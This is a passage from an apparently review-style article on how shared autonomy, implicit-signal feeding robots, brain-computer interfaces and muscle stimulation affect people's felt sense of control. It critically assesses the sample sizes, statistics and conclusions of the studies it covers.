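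Yang and colleagues conclude that an autonomous robot can preserve the user's sense of agency if the user programs it. However, 2.5 is below the midpoint of the scale, so "preserve" is somewhat too strong. The descriptions of the two autonomous robots also differed in other ways besides who had programmed them. Participants read that they could take over the user-taught robot with a controller if they were unhappy with its behaviour. They read of no such option for the fully autonomous robot, and they were told that it might start tasks without being asked. (All four robots had an off switch.) Participants may therefore have felt more agency with the user-taught robot because they set its rules, because they could take over and steer it, or because they knew it would not act on its own initiative.

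The participants did not always want the robot that gave them the most agency. For watering plants or fetching the post, they mostly preferred the two autonomous robots. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine, they overwhelmingly preferred the robot they would drive themselves, and the fully autonomous one ranked last.

### What people choose when they can

Collier and colleagues also let participants set α themselves. In 192 further trials, people picked up a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee and could turn the dial at any time. α started at 0.5 and stayed at or near that value, on average, in 53.6% of the trials. In two-thirds of the trials, people never adjusted it while working.

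Participants may have liked an even split, or they may have left the dial alone because using it was one more thing to think about. Starting the dial at 0.2 for some people and 0.8 for others would show which. The trials away from the default are more informative. People chose nearly full autonomy (average α around 1) in 20.3% of trials and no help (average α of 0) in only 4.7%, even though they had felt least in control at high α.

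In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) likewise let users customise how an assistive arm shared control with them. All 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, settled on a form of assistance. According to Collier and colleagues, the participants chose settings that did not give the best performance, even after trying the setting that did.

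The most direct evidence about people with motor impairments comes from *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), in which ten people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for one or two hours a week over three weeks. Some controlled every movement and rotation of the gripper. The others clicked on an object on a screen, and the arm fetched it. By the end, both methods took about the same time and the automatic one took much less effort, but its users were not correspondingly more satisfied.

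Each person in this trial used only one of the two methods and so could not compare them. The trial therefore does not establish that disabled users prefer manual control, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that they do. *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues), an earlier paper that appears to describe the same trial, reports average satisfaction of 2.19 with manual control and 2.00 with automatic control, on a scale from −3 to +3. The difference is small compared with the variation among users of the automatic method (a standard deviation of 0.67), and the paper reports no significance test for it. The questionnaire covered competence, adaptability and self-esteem, not control, but in interviews people said they were satisfied with being in charge during manual operation.

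In the same paper, users who needed more clicks with the automatic method were much less satisfied (r = −0.90), while the relationship was weak with manual control (r = −0.30). These figures are rough because there were so few participants, but they suggest that users forgive their own mistakes more readily than the machine's.

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues studied the preferences of people with mobility impairments for a feeding robot. According to Collier and colleagues' summary, participants tended to prefer the methods that took more effort but gave them more control.

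A newer study suggests the opposite, but with different users. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 healthy adults in pairs. Each person directed a robot in a simulated kitchen, and each pair had ten minutes to serve both people the right food and drink. With assisted teleoperation, users steered the robot by looking at directions on the screen, selected objects by gaze and chose between two actions by imagining movements. With shared autonomy, they only looked at a destination and the robot drove there. With full automation, they chose a meal and a drink by imagining movements, and the robot did the rest.

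| Method | Successful sessions | Sessions that ran out of time | Average time spent giving commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted teleoperation | 2 of 15 | 10 | 250 seconds |
| Shared autonomy | 12 of 15 | 1 | 143 seconds |
| Full automation | 10 of 15 | 0 | 17 seconds |

Participants generally preferred full automation, which also had the lowest workload. None of its five failures came from running out of time, so participants must have received the wrong item in a third of the sessions. They apparently cared more about convenience than about these errors, but they could fetch things for themselves. Douglas and colleagues suggest that people with severe motor impairments might care more about keeping control.

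None of the pairwise comparisons of sense of agency was significant, although the paper's introduction describes assisted teleoperation as significantly worse. The closest to significance was higher positive agency with shared autonomy than with full automation (p = 0.065). Assisted teleoperation left the most to the user but did not clearly give people a stronger feeling of control, perhaps because it rarely worked.

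### What explains the conflict?

The share of control held by the machine can't explain it. The computer in the tracking task placed the cursor according to this rule:

cursor position = (1 − α) × joystick position + α × target position

This is the weighted sum Collier and colleagues used for their robot arm, applied to positions instead of directions. People felt less control over the arm as α rose, but they felt about as much control over the cursor at α = 0.9 as at α = 0, so something other than α must account for the difference.

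| Study | Task | Did the machine overrule movements? | Did results improve? | Felt control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berberian and colleagues | Redirecting an aircraft | No, it took over steps | Not reported | Fell |
| Collier and colleagues | Guiding a robot arm | Yes | Yes, shorter paths | Fell |
| Ueda and colleagues | Tracking a bar | Yes | Yes | Rose at 33%, fell above 90% |
| Wen and colleagues | Steering a dot | Yes | Yes, at longer delays | Rose at longer delays |
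| Wen and colleagues | Emergency braking | Hardly, it braked as drivers would | Yes, steadier speed | No clear change |

**Continuous input** alone does not stop people from feeling less in control. People moved the joystick throughout with both the robot arm and the tracking task at 95% automation, and felt less in control in both. Continuous input may still help, because people can credit the machine's success to their own movements. No one has compared it with a single button press while keeping the machine's help the same.

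**Better results** make people feel more in control. *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018) isolated this effect by having people steer a dot to a target that changed colour unpredictably. Success depended on the target's colour when the dot arrived, so successes and failures felt almost identical until the end. People still said they had been more in control after a success. But a good result can't fully make up for the control a machine takes over. People felt less in control with the robot arm, although it took shorter paths, and with the fully automated cursor, although it tracked perfectly.

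**Overruled movements** also matter, but apparently only if people notice them. The students steering the dot lost two presses in five without feeling less in control. A user who pushes a joystick left and watches the arm go right would almost certainly notice. Ueda and colleagues found a sign of this in their data, where control ratings were lower when the cursor was further from where the joystick alone would have put it. Wen and colleagues think that drivers felt less agency with steering assistance because they could easily detect it.

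Knowing that help exists is different from noticing that a movement has been overruled. In a later version of the dot experiment, described in a review by Wen and colleagues, help made people feel more in control even when they knew about it. The review also describes operators controlling a construction machine remotely. They felt nearly as much agency as with manual control when the system blended their path with an ideal one, but much less when it helped them towards the goal instead. Wen and colleagues attribute this drop to poor feedback about the immediate effects of the operators' movements.

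The most likely explanation is therefore that help raises people's sense of control when it improves the result without visibly contradicting what they are doing, and lowers it when the contradiction is obvious. This fits the steering tasks and the robot arm. It does not fit the aircraft task, where the computer did not contradict anyone and people had less to do. It also relies on comparing quite different experiments. A direct test would repeat the tracking task at 66% automation and show some participants a second cursor at the position set by the joystick alone. The help and the result would stay the same, but these participants could see the computer overruling them.

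The idea that **who sets the rules** affects how much control people feel remains almost untested. Only the survey by Yang and colleagues supports it, and the chance to take over could explain that result instead. Collier and colleagues could have tested it with their dial, but they collected no agency ratings in those trials. A study could test it by letting one person set α and giving a second person the same settings without a choice. If the first person felt more in control, the difference would have to come from having chosen, since the robot would have helped both equally.

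## Do people feel in control of robots that read implicit signals?

People who try robots that read implicit signals mostly report feeling in control, at least compared with robots that ignore those signals. In the main laboratory study, participants felt about as much control over a feeding robot that responds to chewing and talking as over one that waits for them to open their mouths. But they had practised the behaviour that pauses the robot, and some used it on purpose, so the study does not show whether people can feel in control without giving commands.

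### Three ways to time a bite

Padmanabha and colleagues compared WAFFLE with the 45-second timer and the mouth-open method, in which the robot asked diners aloud to open their mouths when they were ready for a bite. Fifteen people without motor impairments, aged 19 to 28, sat in a wheelchair with straps that restricted their movement. They had three trials in a row with each method while eating alone and three more while talking with a researcher. After each set of trials, they rated statements from 1 to 7, where 7 meant strong agreement. Their individual answers give these averages for eating in company:

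| Statement | Timer | Mouth-open | WAFFLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| I felt in control of the robot | 3.3 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| The robot understands when I want a bite | 3.4 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| I was not distracted | 4.7 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| The method required no mental workload | 5.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| The method required no physical workload | 6.2 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| The robot allowed natural conversation | 5.0 | 3.4 | 5.9 |

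People felt significantly more in control with WAFFLE than with the timer, although the arbitration weight α is 1 for both. The tests found no difference in felt control between WAFFLE and the mouth-open method, but WAFFLE took less mental and physical work than the mouth-open method and about as little as the timer.

The average ratings for control were equal, but individual ratings differed. Six people felt more in control with WAFFLE, four with mouth-open, and five gave both the same score. A study of 15 people could also miss a modest difference.

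When people ate alone, their control ratings averaged 2.9 for the timer and 6.1 for mouth-open. There is no reliable average for WAFFLE in this setting, because the paper's appendix lists identical answers for WAFFLE and mouth-open. That must be a mistake, since the paper's tests found differences between the two. According to those tests, people again felt more in control with WAFFLE than with the timer, and about as in control as with mouth-open. WAFFLE took less physical work than mouth-open, but not reliably less mental work.

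People rated their control with mouth-open a full point lower in company than alone, and ten of the 15 gave it a lower score. The robot followed the same rule in both settings, but it may have been harder to use during conversation. One participant said the camera missed an open mouth more often then, and another suspected it registered speaking as a cue. People may also have been rating their control over the social situation as well as the arm. One said mouth-open gave the most control over the robot's timing, while the timer gave the most control over social interactions.

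Opening the mouth was a rather poor example of an explicit command. Four participants complained that the camera was slow or failed to detect their mouths, and some found the robot's spoken requests disruptive. Diners who can press a button might find a reliable one less work and feel more in control using it. The study therefore can't establish that implicit timing matches explicit control in general.

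### Timing and felt control

Participants also judged the timing of the bites. The table gives the number who called it appropriate and the number who chose "right time" on a scale from very early to very late:

| Judgement | Timer | Mouth-open | WAFFLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate, eating alone | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Right time, eating alone | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Appropriate, in company | 13 | 11 | 13 |
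| Right time, in company | 8 | 5 | 8 |

The timer was at a disadvantage when people ate alone. Its interval follows an earlier feeding study, *Human-Robot Commensality* (Ondras, Anwar and colleagues, 2022), which derived a 44.5-second wait from the pace of people eating in groups of three. People who aren't talking usually want food sooner, and all 15 participants found the timer late.

The results from meals with other people are more informative about control, because as many people approved of the timer's bites as of WAFFLE's. Yet felt control was 1.8 points higher with WAFFLE. If felt control depended only on whether bites came when people wanted them, the two scores should have been closer. Influencing the arm, or knowing that they can, apparently also makes people feel more in control.

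The study can't separate the effect of having influence from the effect of knowing about it. The researchers had explained the timer to participants, who could have given it a low rating because they knew it didn't respond to them. On the two-step account, such a rating would be a judgement of agency and need not reflect what they felt during the meal.

### Preferring a robot and feeling in control of it

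Of the 15 participants, 13 ranked WAFFLE first after eating alone, and 10 did after eating in company. In the final ranking, 13 put it first. The researchers did not name the methods until that final ranking, but a method in which the robot asks people to open their mouths is easy to recognise.

These rankings do not measure how in control participants felt. When asked which methods had made them feel in control, seven participants put mouth-open first, two put WAFFLE first and one put the timer first, while five did not single one out. Six of the seven who put mouth-open first still preferred WAFFLE, often because it took less work or suited conversation better.

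Their answers also don't always match their ratings. Of the seven who said mouth-open gave them more control, three had rated it higher for control in company, three had rated WAFFLE higher, and one had rated them equally. They may have been thinking of the meal they ate alone when they answered the open question. A single rating and a question about which method gave more control can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same person.

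The participants who favoured mouth-open mostly wanted a clear way to ask for food. One said the robot would not move until told to. Another felt less in control with the other methods because they had no explicit signal of readiness. A third found it easiest to refuse a bite with mouth-open, whereas stopping WAFFLE meant talking, chewing or pretending to chew.

One of the two participants who favoured WAFFLE said they felt able to stop the arm at any time, whereas with mouth-open they couldn't change their mind after signalling. The two groups seem to have valued different kinds of control, since mouth-open let people choose when the arm started and WAFFLE let them delay it while it was moving. One participant suggested using an open mouth to start the arm and the wearable sensors to slow or stop it.

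Two participants preferred the timer. The first could plan what to say because the robot kept to a schedule. The second "ironically" felt most in control with the timer because the other two methods took so much effort and often misread the signals.

The study by Ondras and colleagues gives another reason to distinguish preference from control. Their robot fed one person in each of ten groups of three. It timed each bite with a learned model that used the two companions' speech, gaze and posture, as well as how many bites the diner had taken and how long ago the last one was. The model did not use the diner's own speech or movements. When they had to choose, diners preferred this robot to one that waited for them to open their mouths, although it gave them far less control over the timing.

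When participants rated the two methods separately, most measures showed no significant difference. Ondras and colleagues think this is probably because the mouth-open method gives users full control of the timing. This explanation is a guess, because the questions they describe cover timing, distraction, conversation, comfort, reliability and trust, but not control.

### Two people at home

Padmanabha and colleagues then took WAFFLE to the homes of a man with a spinal cord injury and a woman with multiple sclerosis. Each ate six bites alone and six with company.

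| Rating (1 to 7) | Man, alone | Man, in company | Woman, alone | Woman, in company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In control | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| No mental workload | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| No physical workload | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Both said the timing was right, although the woman found it slightly early when she was with other people. She also recalled one head movement that the robot didn't respond to, but thought it might have been too slight.

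These are high ratings from the people for whom such robots are meant, but two people who ate 12 bites each can't represent disabled users. They also tried only WAFFLE, so their ratings can't be compared with ratings of the timer or mouth-open methods. Both had previously used the same feeding robot by triggering each bite on a web page, and the man had to move the cursor with his nose. They may have rated WAFFLE highly partly because it was easier to use. Unlike the laboratory participants, they had also chosen how assertive the robot should be, which may have increased their sense of control.

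The woman found the robot "way better" than her human caregivers. She often has to tell them to wait until she has finished chewing, and they sometimes watch television instead of her. For people in her position, the alternative to a robot that reads their behaviour may be a distracted person, and how much in control they feel is likely to depend on that comparison.

### Adaptive speed and distance

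CRAFTT, the feeding robot that adjusts its speed and distance, allows a different test because its users didn't know it was adapting. Gupta and colleagues had 26 people without impairments use both the adaptive robot and a version with fixed behaviour. The researchers measured comfort, efficiency, trust, willingness to rely on the robot, perceived safety, fluency, technology acceptance and cognitive load, but not whether people felt in control.

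Evidence about control comes instead from a question at the end of the session, which asked participants which robot they would choose if they needed help, and why. Most of the participants Gupta and colleagues quote chose the adaptive robot, and several said it understood or responded to them. One said it "respected my boundaries". Others chose it on a "gut feeling" and could not explain the difference. Some preferred the fixed version because it was more consistent.

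Participants praised the adaptive robot for opposite reasons. One liked that it was faster, and another that it was slower. One liked that it came closer, because they had to lean less, while another preferred that it stopped further away. All nine comments that Gupta and colleagues counted under this theme were positive. The robot had settled on different behaviour for different people, so participants were probably not just being polite about a new machine.

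Even so, people can feel understood without feeling in control, as a patient may with a good nurse. The robot could also have suited people better without their noticing any link to their reactions. Giving some participants the speeds and distances recorded from someone with similar tastes would help to separate these explanations. If they felt equally understood, the comfort of the settings would explain their answers better than the robot's response to them.

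### What the joint analysis of comments found

Gupta and colleagues (2026) sorted the comments from both feeding studies into themes. In 11 of 15 relevant responses about WAFFLE and 13 of 15 about CRAFTT, people described feeling in control when the robot seemed to respond to their actions or state. The researchers conclude that a rough intuition of how the robot responds may be enough for people to feel in control.

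The WAFFLE count is stronger evidence because one of the four questions analysed was directly about control. The CRAFTT question was not, and the annotator first sorted the answers under perceived responsiveness, intuitive interaction and personalisation. Gupta and colleagues made these categories part of "sense of control" only when they merged them with the WAFFLE themes. The 13 in 15 are therefore comments that fitted a category the researchers had linked to control, not necessarily statements that people felt in control.

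The denominators also include only comments that the annotator judged relevant. For workload, Gupta and colleagues report that all seven relevant responses for WAFFLE and all four for CRAFTT described less effort. Yet one WAFFLE participant complained of "too much effort and time and focus dedicated to controlling the robot" with both WAFFLE and mouth-open. That complaint answered one of the four questions in the analysis, so it is hard to see why it wasn't relevant.

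In each study, a single annotator sorted the comments, starting with themes the researchers expected to find, and some of the paper's authors had helped build the robots. This doesn't make the themes wrong, but a second person sorting the same comments independently would have shown how much the counts depend on one reader's judgement.

Gupta and colleagues also argue that a robot's errors can create work for people, who watch it more closely when it misreads them. They cite a participant who said that WAFFLE sometimes missed their chewing. The argument is plausible, but the quoted comment doesn't mention watching, and the same participant said they were too distracted by the conversation to notice the robot waiting. There is clearer evidence of extra work from people who held still or looked for ways to delay the arm.

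Another theme, contextual awareness, covers how well the robot fitted into a conversation. Four of five relevant responses from people without impairments, and one of two from people with impairments, described WAFFLE as the least disruptive method. Gupta and colleagues treat this as control over one's environment. It matters to diners, but a robot can avoid disrupting a conversation without giving anyone control over the robot, as the timer did for some participants.

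### Did people feel in control without giving commands?

Gupta and colleagues propose that robots responding to natural signals may let people feel in control "even if they don't actually have any explicit control input". WAFFLE has no button, but its users had practised the behaviour that pauses the arm. Anyone who then kept still so that the arm would bring the food was giving an explicit command.

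The two home users described doing this. The woman said the most she had to think about was "shutting up and not moving, so I can eat". The man called the method a "different chain of commands" from opening his mouth. Gupta and colleagues quote him as saying that he was in control of the meal and that the robot stopped when he wanted. They combine two separate answers and leave out what he said next: "From the commands you gave me, it seemed to work pretty good." He apparently felt in control at least partly because he knew how to make the robot respond.

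Other participants seem to have used WAFFLE without thinking about it. One said it did not require them to do anything actively, and rated their control 5 in company. The participant who was too absorbed in conversation to notice the robot waiting gave WAFFLE 4, the midpoint, and mouth-open 6. Missed chewing might explain that lower score, and two people are too few to prove much. Still, their answers suggest that when people's signals really are implicit, they may feel less in control than the average of 5.1 implies.

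Testing the claim would require control ratings from people who had never learned the cues. But people who try several robots may carry over what they learned from the first. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) tested ways for a robot to detect its own mistakes. To guard against carryover, the researchers told participants before the second task that they would be using a different robot system, so that they would form a new idea of how it worked. The study also divided its 28 participants into two groups of 14, each using one detection method, so no participant could compare the two.

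CRAFTT's participants come closest to the required group, because nobody told them that the robot was adapting. Some still felt that it reacted to them, and one believed that their reactions could stop it. These comments support the modest claim that some people sense an influence over a robot without being told that they have any. Without a control rating, it is unknown how many participants felt in control or how strongly.

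### Robots that read gaze and brain signals

Gupta and colleagues note that most earlier work on such robots focused more on how well the robots performed tasks than on how users perceived them. The few recent user reports come from robots that differ considerably from WAFFLE and CRAFTT.

*Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) describes studies in which people used their gaze to direct an arm, while a hidden person stood in for part of the software. Participants liked the quick reactions and found the control intuitive. But two were unsure whether the robot would stop if they looked away during a task. They didn't know whether looking away was a command, an implicit signal or neither. A general question about how intuitive the control felt would not have revealed this uncertainty. Participants also felt safer because the robot stayed at the edge of the table, a limit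 set by the designers that didn't depend on how well the robot read their eyes.

In *Brain-Robot Interface for Exercise Mimicry* (2025), six physiotherapists and 16 patients with weakness on one side of the body used a robot that copied an arm-lifting exercise. They first repeated the exercise while software learned to distinguish their brain activity when lifting from that at rest. The robot then tried to copy them whenever it detected the lifting pattern. Because the participants had trained this signal as a command, their sense of control over the robot would not show whether people feel in control of a robot that reads an involuntary response to an error.

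*Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (2026) tested deliberate gestures, such as flapping the elbow, for controlling an artificial limb. A hybrid mode had a better overall workload profile than the manual and autonomous modes, with average ratings of 3.8 out of 10 for effort and 3.0 for mental demand. One participant, born with differences in both upper limbs, felt most comfortable with manual control because it was predictable, but would have preferred the autonomous mode for daily use if it had been more reliable.

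## When do people feel more control than they have?

One CRAFTT user believed that their reactions could stop the robot, but nobody tested this. In other experiments, researchers set how much control people actually had, and some participants claimed control over things they could not affect, mostly when the machine did what they wanted or expected. None of these experiments used a robot that acts on implicit signals, so applying their findings to such robots requires some argument.

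### The result matches the goal

Evans and colleagues had 15 people move a cursor to the left or right edge of a screen by imagining clasping their left or right hand. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity, and software inferred which hand they were imagining. Everyone practised until the software got the direction right more than 75% of the time. In the main trials, an arrow showed participants which hand to imagine, and the experimenters interfered with the cursor. After each trial, participants answered yes or no when asked if they had felt in control of the cursor.

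| What the cursor did | Trials with a "yes" |
|---|---|
| Followed the brain signal without added delay | 84% |
| Followed it 3.75 seconds late | 58% |
| Moved the opposite way, at any delay | 20% to 34% |
| Moved at random | 39% |

People could not influence, steer or veto the random cursor, yet they claimed to control it on 39% of trials. Yon and colleagues found a similar rate of false claims, 36%, when people moved their real hands. Individuals varied widely around the 39% average, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points.

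Whether people said they were in control depended on how much of the time the cursor moved towards the side the arrow had indicated. When it did so about 65% of the time, they were as likely to say yes as no, and this was roughly true whether the cursor was obeying them, reversing their commands or moving at random. How accurately the software read the correct hand from their brain activity explained almost none of the remaining variation in their answers.

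This is why interference could make people feel more in control. Suppose a participant tries to imagine her left hand, but the software detects "right" 70% of the time. A cursor that follows the software's output moves left only 30% of the time, and she will probably say that she wasn't controlling it. If the experimenters reverse the cursor, they correct for her poor control. The cursor then moves left 70% of the time, and she will more likely than not say that she was controlling it.

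The participants were beginners, and imagining a movement produces no sensation of a moving limb, so they had to judge their control mostly from the screen. Evans and colleagues suggest that skilled users might rely more on internal signals. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) studied a skilled user, a man with tetraplegia who had electrodes implanted in his motor cortex. When he attempted a hand movement, a stimulation sleeve moved his own hand while he watched a virtual one. He consistently said he had generated the movement when both hands did what he had attempted, and consistently denied it when both did the opposite.

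When the two hands disagreed, his answers depended little on which one was right, so vision did not dominate as it had for the beginners. His answers did vary with the phase of a slow brain rhythm about a quarter of a second before the movement, so some of the variation in felt control may come from the user's state before the machine acts. But a reversed movement also defeated his goal, so the study doesn't show whether he would have noticed if a machine misread him but still did what he wanted.

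The cursor result should also apply to a feeding robot whose user is waiting for the next bite. If the arm comes when she wants it, she may feel that she caused it to come, even if she didn't. The result should apply less well to a diner absorbed in conversation, because the cursor participants were trying to control something throughout. False claims of control should be most common among users who know the robot responds to them and are trying to influence it.

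### False successes from brain-machine interfaces

Other researchers have built interfaces that only appear to read the brain. In Bashford and Mehring's *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand* (2015), people imagined clenching a hand and watched an artificial one respond on 80% of attempts, although their brain activity had no effect on it. Most believed they were controlling it, and these people, but no others, also felt that the hand belonged to them. In a baseline condition, where people knew they had no control, they had neither feeling. Bashford and Mehring wonder whether people would still believe they had control if the hand responded only 20% of the time.

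Partly false feedback can also raise people's sense of control. *Mine Works Better* (Ziadeh, Gulyas et al., 2021) describes an experiment by Alimardani et al. in which people operated a robot's hands by imagining movements. With genuine feedback, the hands responded 80% of the time and people rated their agency 3.1 out of 7. When the researchers added false successes to bring the rate to 90%, the rating rose to 4.6. In a study by Hougaard et al., false successes raised people's sense of control even when they came one to four seconds after the attempt.

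These illusions can also change how well people control the interface. According to Ziadeh and colleagues, Barbero and Grosse-Wentrup found that feedback that overstated people's performance helped those who had been controlling their interface poorly but impaired those who had been controlling it well. Adding false successes to encourage users could therefore reduce the most capable users' actual control.

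The machine's appearance may also make people feel more control than they have. Ziadeh and colleagues had 22 people pop virtual balloons by imagining that they were making a fist. In one condition a virtual hand squeezed the balloon, and in the other condition a pair of blocks squeezed it. Success rates were similar, but the hand felt much more like part of the participant's body, and people who felt more ownership also felt more agency (r = 0.47), even after the researchers controlled for performance. If ownership causes felt control, which this correlation does not prove, a lifelike prosthetic hand could create more false confidence than a robot arm bolted to a table.

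People notice poor control when they can see the failures. In experiments by Caspar and colleagues, people who experienced less control over a robotic hand also felt less agency. False successes can keep people from noticing poor control by hiding the failures.

People in the fully faked condition had no influence, steering or veto, and a robot that reads error-related potentials could put its user in much the same position. Suppose the robot's arm starts towards the wrong cup, the user notices, and the arm turns back. The robot may have detected her brain's response, or it may have detected the mistake from camera images alone. The movement looks the same to her either way, so if she knows about the brain sensor, she may think she caused the correction in both cases.

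### People know what is about to happen

In *Virtual Co-Embodiment* (Fribourg, Ogawa and colleagues, 2020), 12 pairs of men took part, and each pair shared one virtual body. Both partners wore headsets and saw the body in first person. Its right hand appeared at a weighted average of the positions of their real hands, and the weights varied from trial to trial. A man with a weight of 25% moved the virtual hand a quarter as much as he moved his own, and his partner contributed the rest of its movement.

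The pair had to touch one of four spheres. In some trials each man chose a sphere for himself, without knowing his partner's choice. In others the display marked the sphere for both of them, and in others again it also marked the path to follow. After each trial, both rated from 1 to 7 how much they had felt in control. The straight lines that best fit their ratings give these values:

| Actual share of control | Free choice | Marked sphere | Marked sphere and path |
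|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 100% | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.9 |

The men judged their control quite well, since their ratings rose steadily with their actual share. But when their share was 0% and the partner alone moved the body, they felt more control if the display had marked the sphere. One wrote that when a task went very well, he wondered whether he had moved the arm himself.

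The illusion was modest. A rating of 2.9 is below the middle of the scale, so most men knew they were not in charge. The 1.8 rating for free choice suggests that people rarely choose the lowest number even when they feel almost no control. Marking the sphere raised the rating by about 1.1 points, about as much as hearing the helper's instructions did in the mirror experiment by Wegner and colleagues.

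It is uncertain whether foreknowledge caused the increase. When both partners knew the target, they reached in the same direction, so the virtual hand stayed closer to each man's real hand. Ratings fell as that distance grew (rank correlation about −0.84). Marking the path as well as the target sphere gave the men even more foreknowledge, but when they had no control, they gave lower ratings than when only the sphere was marked. Perhaps the line marking the path made small deviations easier to see.

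Venkatraj, Meijer and colleagues (*ShareYourReality*, 2024) found the same advantage for a known target in 20 pairs. Partners' hands also moved more in step when they had a known target. In half the conditions, the controllers vibrated when the partners' hands overlapped. When people chose their own targets, they felt less control with the vibration than without it. The vibration may have reminded them that their partner was also moving the body, or it may just have distracted them.

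A man with a 0% share had no influence or steering, and no veto either, because the virtual hand kept moving if he held still. A diner being fed by a robot also usually knows where the arm is going, but she makes no matching movement that she could mistake for the cause. The mirror experiment, in which people also kept still, is therefore the better guide, and it suggests a small effect. If so, a spoken announcement before each bite would make diners feel slightly more in control of a robot on a timer, without giving them any control.

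### The machine improves their performance

In Wen and colleagues' dot-steering experiment, students could feel more in control when the computer secretly ignored key presses that would have turned the dot away from the square. They may simply have been mistaken, since they had no reason to suspect any help.

Inoue et al. (2017) tested that explanation by telling participants in a similar task whether the computer would assist them. As before, help improved performance and raised felt control when participants were told there was none. Help also raised felt control when participants were told about it, so they still credited themselves with some of their success even when they had another obvious explanation for it.

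Participants could not tell which key presses the computer had ignored just from knowing that it was helping, so they could not easily discount its help. They also had good reason to think that they were having some effect, because many of their presses did turn the dot. Pagliari and colleagues describe a similar pattern in other research, where people's judgements of agency followed performance even when they knew that the performance was largely due to external factors.

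The participants could steer the dot towards the square, but they could not steer it away or override the computer when it ignored a press. They had no reason to steer the dot anywhere else, so they never tried and never found out that they couldn't. A participant who had decided halfway through to avoid the square would have found out at once.

Of these findings, this one should carry over best to implicit-signal robots, because they are designed to improve outcomes without asking for commands. A feeding robot could time bites better by learning how long a diner usually takes between them, without responding any more to her chewing. She might then feel more in control, even though her influence would be the same or smaller. When people feel more control with an improved robot, researchers should check whether the robot has also become more responsive to them.

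### The machine acts just before they would have

In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) used electrical muscle stimulation, in which a current through the skin makes a muscle contract. Twelve people used their ring finger to tap a target as soon as it appeared on a touchscreen. Electrodes on the forearm made the same finger tap at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after. After each tap, people rated their agency from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

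When the stimulation came at the same time as the target, ratings averaged 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds later, close to the time people needed to react by themselves, ratings averaged 6.81, but the stimulation saved no time. Taps that came up to 80 milliseconds earlier than the person's normal reaction received 5.13 on average, and taps about 160 milliseconds early received 1.89. With agency rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and g standing for the time gained in milliseconds, the fitted curve is

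agency = 1 / (1 + e^(0.017 × (g − 77.6)))

This gives an agency score of 0.65 for a speed gain of 40 milliseconds, 0.49 for 80 and 0.20 for 160. Kasahara and colleagues recommend aiming for 80 milliseconds to balance speed and agency equally. The agency score at that point is only about halfway up the scale, so the phrase "without compromising agency" in the paper's subtitle overstates the result.

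In a second experiment, 12 new people received the stimulation 160 milliseconds after the target. The finger takes about 40 milliseconds to respond, so it moved about 200 milliseconds after the target. That would save 80 milliseconds for someone who normally reacts in 280, but these participants had averaged 229 in practice, so they gained only about 30. They felt more agency than when the stimulation came with the target, but less than when they tapped by themselves and felt only a harmless tingle. The timing preserved agency only when they were about to tap anyway. When they relaxed and let the stimulation move their finger at the same 160 milliseconds, their agency ratings averaged 1.1.

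The participants in Kasahara and colleagues' study could not influence or veto the stimulation, which came at a fixed time whatever they did. The researchers had deliberately removed choice from the task, so nobody had a reason to hold back. *Primed Action* (Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes, 2025) reports that the method works much less well when people have to decide whether to press and the machine's decision differs from theirs.

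Tanaka and colleagues also repeated the muscle stimulation with 12 people, adjusting its timing for each person, and compared it with a magnetic pulse to the brain too weak to cause movement. Reaction times did not differ reliably between the two methods, but people felt substantially less agency with muscle stimulation, and less than in the 2019 study. Tanaka and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the contrast with the other conditions, none of which moved anyone's finger involuntarily. If they are right, how much agency muscle stimulation appears to preserve depends heavily on what else participants have tried.

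In *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, Nagai, Matsui and colleagues (2024) measured intentional binding as well as ratings to find a good moment to stimulate. They found a moment when stimulation sped up a finger press while maintaining the sense of agency. But the binding measure is questionable. In the first experiment, with 48 people, the perceived time of a voluntary press shifted 36 milliseconds towards the tone it caused, and that of a stimulated press shifted 13 milliseconds. The first shift was statistically significant and the second just missed the threshold (p = 0.0503), which doesn't by itself establish that the two shifts differ.

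Timing also affects people's sense of agency when a robot assists a movement. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (2025) tested a device that tightened a prosthetic grip when an object began to slip. The help improved people's reactions to slips but reduced their sense of agency. The loss was smaller when the help came after 400 or 500 milliseconds, about when users would have reacted themselves. Agency appeared to fall again when the help came later. A few people reported high agency and did not notice the help when it matched their own timing.

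Newer devices act when they detect a sign that the person intends to move. In *Sense of Agency in Closed-Loop Muscle Stimulation* (Gehrke, Terfurth and Gramann, 2024), software stimulated the finger when it detected the readiness potential, a change in brain activity that precedes a voluntary movement. People felt more agency than when the stimulation came without any intention to move, but less than when they moved unaided. This is the closest of these experiments to implicit control, because people do not produce a readiness potential as a command. Their brain activity influenced the stimulation, but the detector was far from perfect (an F1 score of 0.7, where 1 means no errors).

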